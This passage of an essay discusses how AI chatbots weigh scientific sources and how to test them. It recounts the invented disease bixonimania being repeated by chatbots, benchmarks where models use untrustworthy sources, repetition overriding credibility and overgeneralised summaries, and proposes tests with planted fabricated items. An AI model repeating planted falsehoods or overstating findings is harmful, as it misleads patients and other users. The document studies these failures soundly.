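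Language models may speed up part of the work. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), researchers had models reanalyse the data from 180 studies, with usable results for 169. The models reached the original conclusion in 80% of those but came close to the original effect size in only 24%. Among the studies that people had also reanalysed, the models reached the original conclusion in 95% of cases and the people in 83%. But a model can reproduce a conclusion that is wrong, and it may have seen the published paper in training. Reanalysis also requires the original data, which SCORE's researchers found for only 24% of the 600 papers they assessed.

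Fraudsters can imitate whatever earns a study more weight. A paper mill can claim a large sample or invent a preregistration as easily as it invents results. Suppose that 10% of the preprints that look like the strong one in the example are fabrications, which always report a positive result. The likelihood ratio for any one of them is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 1}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 1} = \frac{0.91}{0.145} \approx 6.3$$

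and the probability that its claim is true falls from 82% to 61%. Even if only 2% are fabrications, it falls to 77%. The system should therefore give credit only for things it can verify. It can open the registration, check that its date comes before the data collection, and compare the planned outcome with the reported one. When the authors share their data, it can rerun the analysis. Honest researchers also misdescribe their work, as the authors of the retracted paper on high replicability did when they described the whole project as preregistered.

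The last objection is that users can't check a study's weight as easily as they can check whether a journal published it. Few people can tell whether a study's bias was 0.1 or 0.4. A formal rating can also make weak work look respectable. *Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a letter to the BMJ, argues that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies.

Cochrane partly answers this by requiring its reviewers to justify and document every rating. An AI system can do the same in a sentence or two. It could tell the pregnant woman that the evidence linking acetaminophen to autism is of very low certainty, because nobody has run a randomised trial and the link disappears when researchers compare siblings. She can ask her doctor about both reasons without understanding likelihood ratios. The developer could also publish the cut-offs and the figures assumed for each study, so that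 anyone who disputes one can change it and see whether the answer changes.

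## Testing an AI system that applies the rule

A chatbot may ignore a careful rule that its developer published, or it may follow a rule exactly and still mislead people because the rule is wrong. A useful test has to distinguish these two failures. In the best-known test so far, which was informal, a Swedish researcher posted a false claim on the open internet and watched where it spread.

### An invented eye disease

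In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania. She taught students how language models work and wanted an example they could trace from a word's first mention to a chatbot's answer. The disease supposedly discoloured the eyelids of people exposed to too much blue light. Her team described it in two blog posts and two research reports on a preprint server, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

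The team made it obvious that the preprints were fake. The name of the fictitious lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, means "the Lying Loser", as Osmanovic Thunström explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), which lists him with three other fictitious authors, claims to detect the disease with 92% accuracy but also states that "this entire paper is made up". It thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory on the USS Enterprise. The other preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a randomised trial on "fifty made-up individuals", funded by the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation.

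A reader who missed the jokes could still have caught the errors. Both preprints give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red. The trial sorts people into skin types such as Q and Z, although the real scale has six types numbered I to VI. Before the trial began, the exposed group rated the pinkness of their eyelids at 7 out of 10 on average, compared with 4 in the control group. The exposed group's average then rose by three points, so every member must have finished at 10.

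Neither abstract discloses that anything is invented, though both give the wrong wavelengths and the trial's abstract also mentions skin types Q and Z. A system that read only the trial's abstract and missed the errors would have found random assignment, a control group and a p-value below 0.001. The server's screeners didn't stop the hoax either. According to its entry for *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania*, the server received the paper on 15 April 2024 and approved it ten days later.

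Chatbots soon repeated the claim. Chris Stokel-Walker reported the experiment in *Nature* in April 2026, and Smithsonian magazine summarises the article. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were responses to questions that named the disease, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

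Copilot gave its answer in April 2024, and the first preprint went online only on the 26th of that month, so its sources were either a paper less than a week old or nothing but blog posts. Training a model takes months, so Copilot had probably found these pages through a web search. Osmanovic Thunström had expected some kind of filter to keep the preprints out, and was surprised that even the blog posts got through.

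When she described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned her screen time. Asking about the disease by name was a harder test, because hardly anyone except the hoaxers had written about it, so a search would have found little to contradict them.

About two years later, according to Futurism, ChatGPT described bixonimania to *Nature* as probably a made-up or fringe label, then a few days later described it as real. OpenAI replied that its models had become better at giving accurate medical information. These examples don't give a failure rate, which would require a fixed set of questions and a count of the answers.

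### When the publication rule would have stopped it

The hoax then reached a peer-reviewed medical journal. In November 2024 *Cureus*, which is owned by Springer Nature, published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients in India with dark circles around their eyes. One sentence of its discussion calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light, and cites the fake trial. Whoever wrote that sentence can't have read the trial closely, and the journal's reviewers and editors let it through.

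*Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, about a week before *Nature* published its report. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), identifies three irrelevant references in the paper, one of them to a fictitious disease, and says the editors no longer trusted the accuracy or origin of the work. The authors disagreed with the decision. The preprint server withdrew the fake trial on 10 April, and its notice, *Withdrawn*, describes the content as fabricated.

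The version of the rule determines how long a chatbot could have presented bixonimania as real. The table assumes that the *Cureus* paper was the only journal article to treat the disease as real.

| What the rule accepts | When it would have admitted bixonimania |
|---|---|
| Any web page | From the first blog post in early 2024 |
| Preprints, on the same terms as published papers | From 26 April 2024 until the server withdrew them |
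| One journal paper that mentions the claim | From 27 November 2024 to 30 March 2026 |
| Two journal papers that mention the claim | Never |
| One journal paper that tested the claim | Never |
| A systematic review | Never |

A rule that counts a mention as support would have admitted bixonimania for 16 months, and a retraction check would have excluded it only at the end of that period. Requiring a paper to test the claim would have excluded the disease from the start, because Banchhor and colleagues examined dark circles and only mentioned bixonimania. But the preprints would still have met this requirement, because they claimed to report an experiment that tested the claim. Only refusing to accept preprints, or reading them carefully, would have excluded them.

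A program that applied the rule loosely might still have counted the *Cureus* paper as a test. Banchhor and colleagues reported that patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time a day, compared with 3.1 hours for mild cases, and concluded that screen time contributes to the problem. Their study had no control group and only 11 severe cases, and people with worse dark circles may also differ in age, sleep or work. Even a well-supported link between screens and dark circles wouldn't show that a separate disease called bixonimania exists.

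Weighing studies by quality wouldn't necessarily have worked better than the publication rule. Randomised trials start with GRADE's highest rating, so a system that read only the abstract could have rated the fake trial above most real research on dark circles. The trial's scores were impossible, but a system would have had to open the paper and do the arithmetic to notice.

### Telling strong sources from weak ones

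Controlled experiments can measure how often this happens. Ahdritz and Kleiman built one for *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters so that no model could already know the answers. They had GPT-4o write about each one in the style of sources ranging from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to Reddit, fan fiction and unsigned conspiratorial rants. They labeled every document with a web address or other sign of its supposed source, and instructed the models to ignore untrustworthy sources.

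In the simplest task, a model was given one untrustworthy document among 15 irrelevant web pages and asked a question such as how large an agency's budget was. The correct response was "I don't know." OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 answered from the untrustworthy document at least 99% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it still used 4chan 37% of the time and fan fiction 71% of the time.

The models did far better when a good source contradicted the bad one. In 11 of the 12 pairings of a reliable source with a less reliable one, o3 failed to give the reliable source's answer in 1% to 8% of cases. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, failed in 18% to 46%. So the models could recognise a weak source, but they mostly used that ability when they also had a better one. With bixonimania, chatbots had a bad source and almost nothing to contradict it, and they are in the same position with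 any new or obscure claim.

Summaries were harder still. When Ahdritz and Kleiman asked for a factual summary of one reliable and one unreliable document, o3 included material from 4chan, fan fiction or the unsigned rants in 41% to 56% of cases. In one example, Gemini reasoned that fan fiction wasn't a factual source and should be used with caution, but then named a grant programme from the story in its summary.

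Developers have since replaced all of these models, and newer ones may do better. The models also sometimes identified the facts as possibly invented, which could change how they behaved. The sources didn't include a journal or a preprint, so the test doesn't measure whether models treat reviewed papers differently from unreviewed ones.

Repetition can override a model's preference for a better source. In *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026), 13 open-weight models read pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event. The researchers used 7,440 such conflicts and measured how far a model's answer moved when they added the names of the sources:

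$$SP = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named})$$

*P*(*A*) is the probability the model gives to the answer in table *A*. If naming a government office as the source of *A* and a social media user as the source of the rival table raises *P*(*A*) from 50% to 65%, the preference is 15 percentage points. Overall, the models ranked government sources above newspapers, and newspapers above individuals and social media accounts.

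When the researchers showed the social media table twice, the models switched to preferring it over the government's. The average shift was about 30 points when both copies named the same account and 34 points when they named different accounts. But when a single table named both accounts as its source, the shift was only 6 points. The models were responding mainly to the repeated text, and hardly at all to the number of accounts named as sources.

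Prompting the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Additional training worked better. Training combined with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, by 79% in one comparison and kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government source. Schuster and colleagues tested forced choices between short answers, without step-by-step reasoning, so a chatbot that uses such reasoning might behave differently.

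This matters for the publication rule because weak claims are often repeated in several documents. The two blog posts, two preprints and *Cureus* article on bixonimania all had the same origin. A developer shouldn't rely on the model to notice a shared origin, so the search tool should group documents that share a dataset or cite one another for the same claim, and pass them to the model as one piece of evidence.

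A developer cannot find out which sources a model relies on just by asking it. Schuster and colleagues asked their models which of two sources was more credible, in 195 combinations of model and source. In 38 of those, the model named one source but had favoured the other when answering questions.

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead grades the pages that real systems cite. The researchers gave 100 queries to eight language models, Google search and three AI search tools, and collected 3,996 sources. A language model then scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight measures, including relevance, accuracy, neutrality, named authorship and how recently it was updated. GPT-5 came first overall and on six of the eight measures. On neutrality it scored 4.55, compared with 3.62 for Perplexity's Sonar Pro.

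In a separate experiment with DeepSeek models, a model that didn't reason before answering did better with a good search tool than a reasoning model did with a worse one. This suggests that developers should improve search before adding more reasoning. Small gaps in the rankings mean little because the grader's scores differed from those of human graders by about half a point on most measures and by 0.91 on freshness. One of the researchers also works for Gensee, whose search tool came third.

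A good score on these measures wouldn't show that a page supports the claim. The *Cureus* article had one faulty sentence, but it would probably have scored well before its retraction because it had named authors at a teaching hospital, an established publisher and a recent date.

### Claims that grow in the retelling

A chatbot can also choose a good paper and then exaggerate its findings. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee tested this in 2025 with 4,900 summaries that ten language models wrote of scientific texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the original's, for example where a treatment that "was effective" in one group of patients had become one that "is effective". DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in ones written by people.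 Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies didn't solve the problem, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

An answer breaks the rule if it makes a claim stronger than the cited paper's own conclusion. A test that only checked whether each citation led to a real, unretracted paper would not detect this error.

Testers still need to check the citations. In a 2026 audit in *BMJ Open*, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots 50 questions on subjects such as cancer, vaccines and nutrition. They judged about half of the 250 answers problematic, and about a fifth of the 250 highly problematic. None of the chatbots gave a fully accurate list of references. The researchers worded the questions to invite bad advice, so ordinary users may get better answers, but people who have already heard a false claim do ask questions like that.

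### Planting the right items

A developer could combine the strengths of these experiments in one test. The first step is to choose questions and agree on a list of claims that a good answer to each could present as reasonable. The questions should cover some topics with large literatures, like acetaminophen, and some with only one or two studies, where the models in the SMeL Test would have struggled most.

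Testers should next build a closed collection of documents for the system to search, and plant items in it whose status they know. They shouldn't plant anything on the open internet. Osmanovic Thunström consulted doctors and patients beforehand to limit the harm, but the disease she invented still ended up in a journal.

The most informative test items are those where the publication rule and the evidence disagree. This table uses a fairly strict version of the rule, which requires a peer-reviewed, unretracted paper that tested the claim.

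| Planted item | Does the rule admit the claim? | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Published finding that other teams have replicated | Yes | Yes |
| Finding retracted because the data were invented | No | No |
| Claim that a published paper mentions but never tested | No | No |
| Fabricated study in a reviewed journal, not yet retracted | Yes | No |
| Well-supported finding in a regulator's review, never published | No | Yes |
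| Sound preprint with open data that others have reanalysed | No | Yes |

A mistake on the first three rows is wrong under both the rule and the evidence. On the last three, the system can't satisfy both. It can follow the rule and fail the user by leaving out the regulator's finding, or help the user and break the rule by including it. The developer needs to know which of these is happening before deciding whether to fix the software or rewrite the rule.

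Each planted item should come in two versions that differ only in status, such as the same paper with and without a retraction notice. If the system gives the same answer to both, it isn't using the notice. Testers should also vary the order of the documents, since models often favour an answer because of its position.

Testers should ask each question in several ways. One version might be neutral, one might name the false claim, and one might describe only symptoms, because the answers about bixonimania depended on which kind of question the user asked. Testers should also repeat every question on different days, since ChatGPT's answers about bixonimania changed within a week or so.

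The test items have to be new. Bixonimania is now useless for testing, because a chatbot that calls it a hoax may only be repeating the news coverage. Ahdritz and Kleiman's method of generating new invented facts avoids this problem, but the documents presenting those facts should look like real papers and regulators' reviews, and the test should include some real cases to check that the results carry over to them.

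The test also needs to be large. If a system repeats none of 100 planted fabrications, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 30,000 bad answers to a million such questions. Comparing two systems requires even more items. If each is tested on 200 fabrications, a system that repeats 10% of them can't be reliably distinguished from one that repeats 5%.

### Scoring coverage and validity

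Two numbers summarise how well an answer matches the agreed list. *Coverage* is the share of the reasonable claims that the answer includes. *Validity* is the share of the answer's claims that are reasonable. If *R* is the set of reasonable claims and *A* is the set of claims in the answer, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|R|} \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|A|}$$

Suppose that 10 claims are reasonable and the answer gives 8 claims, 6 of which are among the 10. Its coverage is 6/10, or 0.6, because it omits four reasonable claims, and its validity is 6/8, or 0.75, because it includes two unwarranted ones. Sorensen and colleagues define an Overton-pluralistic model as one whose output is exactly the set of reasonable answers, so such a model must score 1 on both measures.

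A developer should report both coverage and validity, because it is easy to maximise either one alone with an answer that would be little use to a pregnant woman with a fever. An answer that lists 40 claims, including all 10 reasonable ones, has a coverage of 1 but a validity of 0.25. An answer that makes only one of the 10 reasonable claims has a validity of 1 but a coverage of 0.1.

The scores don't yet show whether the errors come from the rule or the software. To find out, someone should apply the rule by hand to the same documents. Suppose the rule admits 7 of the 10 reasonable claims, plus 2 unreasonable ones. Its coverage is then 0.7 and its validity is 7/9, or 0.78. Suppose also that the chatbot's 8 claims were 6 of the reasonable claims the rule admits, 1 of the unreasonable claims it admits, and 1 from a retracted paper that it excludes.

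The rule then causes three of the four omissions and the software causes one. Each causes one of the unwarranted claims. Perfect software would raise coverage only from 0.6 to 0.7 and validity from 0.75 to 0.78, so this developer should work on the rule first.

Counting claims requires some judgement. "Acetaminophen is linked to autism and ADHD" could be one claim or two, and splitting it changes both scores. The testers should therefore fix the list and its wording before they see any answers. A claim in an answer should match a claim on the list only if it is no stronger. An answer shouldn't lose marks for mentioning the president's warning if it does so only to explain that the evidence doesn't support it. Two people should score a sample of answers independently, even if a language model scores the rest.

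An average can also hide a dangerous mistake. An instruction to stop taking a necessary drug should count for more than a harmless omission, so the developer should set a separate limit in advance on errors that could injure someone.

### Who should write the list

Everything above depends on the list of reasonable claims. If the list consists of whatever the peer-reviewed literature contains, the test can show whether the software follows the publication rule, but not whether the rule is any good. The rule would score 1 for both coverage and validity no matter how many of the published claims were false. The fabricated study in the table would count as a correct answer, and the regulator's finding would count as an error.

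One solution is to test the rule against evidence that arrived later. Applied to the literature available on 1 July 2020, the strict rule would have been wrong about two of the pandemic's best-known drugs, because it would have admitted Gautret and colleagues' claim for hydroxychloroquine and excluded the dexamethasone preprint. This is a good way to test the rule, but it is a poor way to test a chatbot because the chatbot's training data includes the later evidence on both drugs.

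Replications like those in the SCORE project can also provide a check on a claim that doesn't depend on its publication status. But a claim can be reasonable on the evidence available at the time and later fail to replicate, so a system shouldn't lose marks for mentioning it, only for presenting it with too much confidence.

For most questions, a panel of experts will have to provide the list, and they aren't independent of the journals either. They learned their subject from published papers, and many will trust a finding more if they recognise where it appeared. The organisers can reduce this bias by removing the names of authors and journals, and by including regulators' reviews, preprints and official statistics in the same format. Each expert should rate the claims alone before the panel discusses them.

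The developer shouldn't choose the panel, since it has an interest in a list that its product already satisfies. An independent institute or a medical body would be a better choice, as long as the panel includes people who disagree. For acetaminophen, that means including some researchers sympathetic to the review by Prada and colleagues and others sympathetic to the one by D'Antonio and colleagues. A public survey like the one behind OvertonBench could suggest claims that users have heard and want explained, but its participants shouldn't vote on what the drug does.

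Both sides of a mixed panel could probably accept that some studies find slightly more autism among exposed children, that the Swedish comparison of siblings found no such link, and that an untreated fever also carries risks. They would disagree about whether the drug itself raises the risk of autism. The organisers should mark that claim as contested instead of forcing a majority verdict, and report the scores with and without it.

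The difference can be large. If the panel had split on two of the four claims that the answer in the worked example left out, the answer's coverage would be 6/10, or 0.6, with those two claims on the list and 6/8, or 0.75, without them. A rival system with a coverage of 0.7 could score higher or lower than this one, depending on which list the organisers used.
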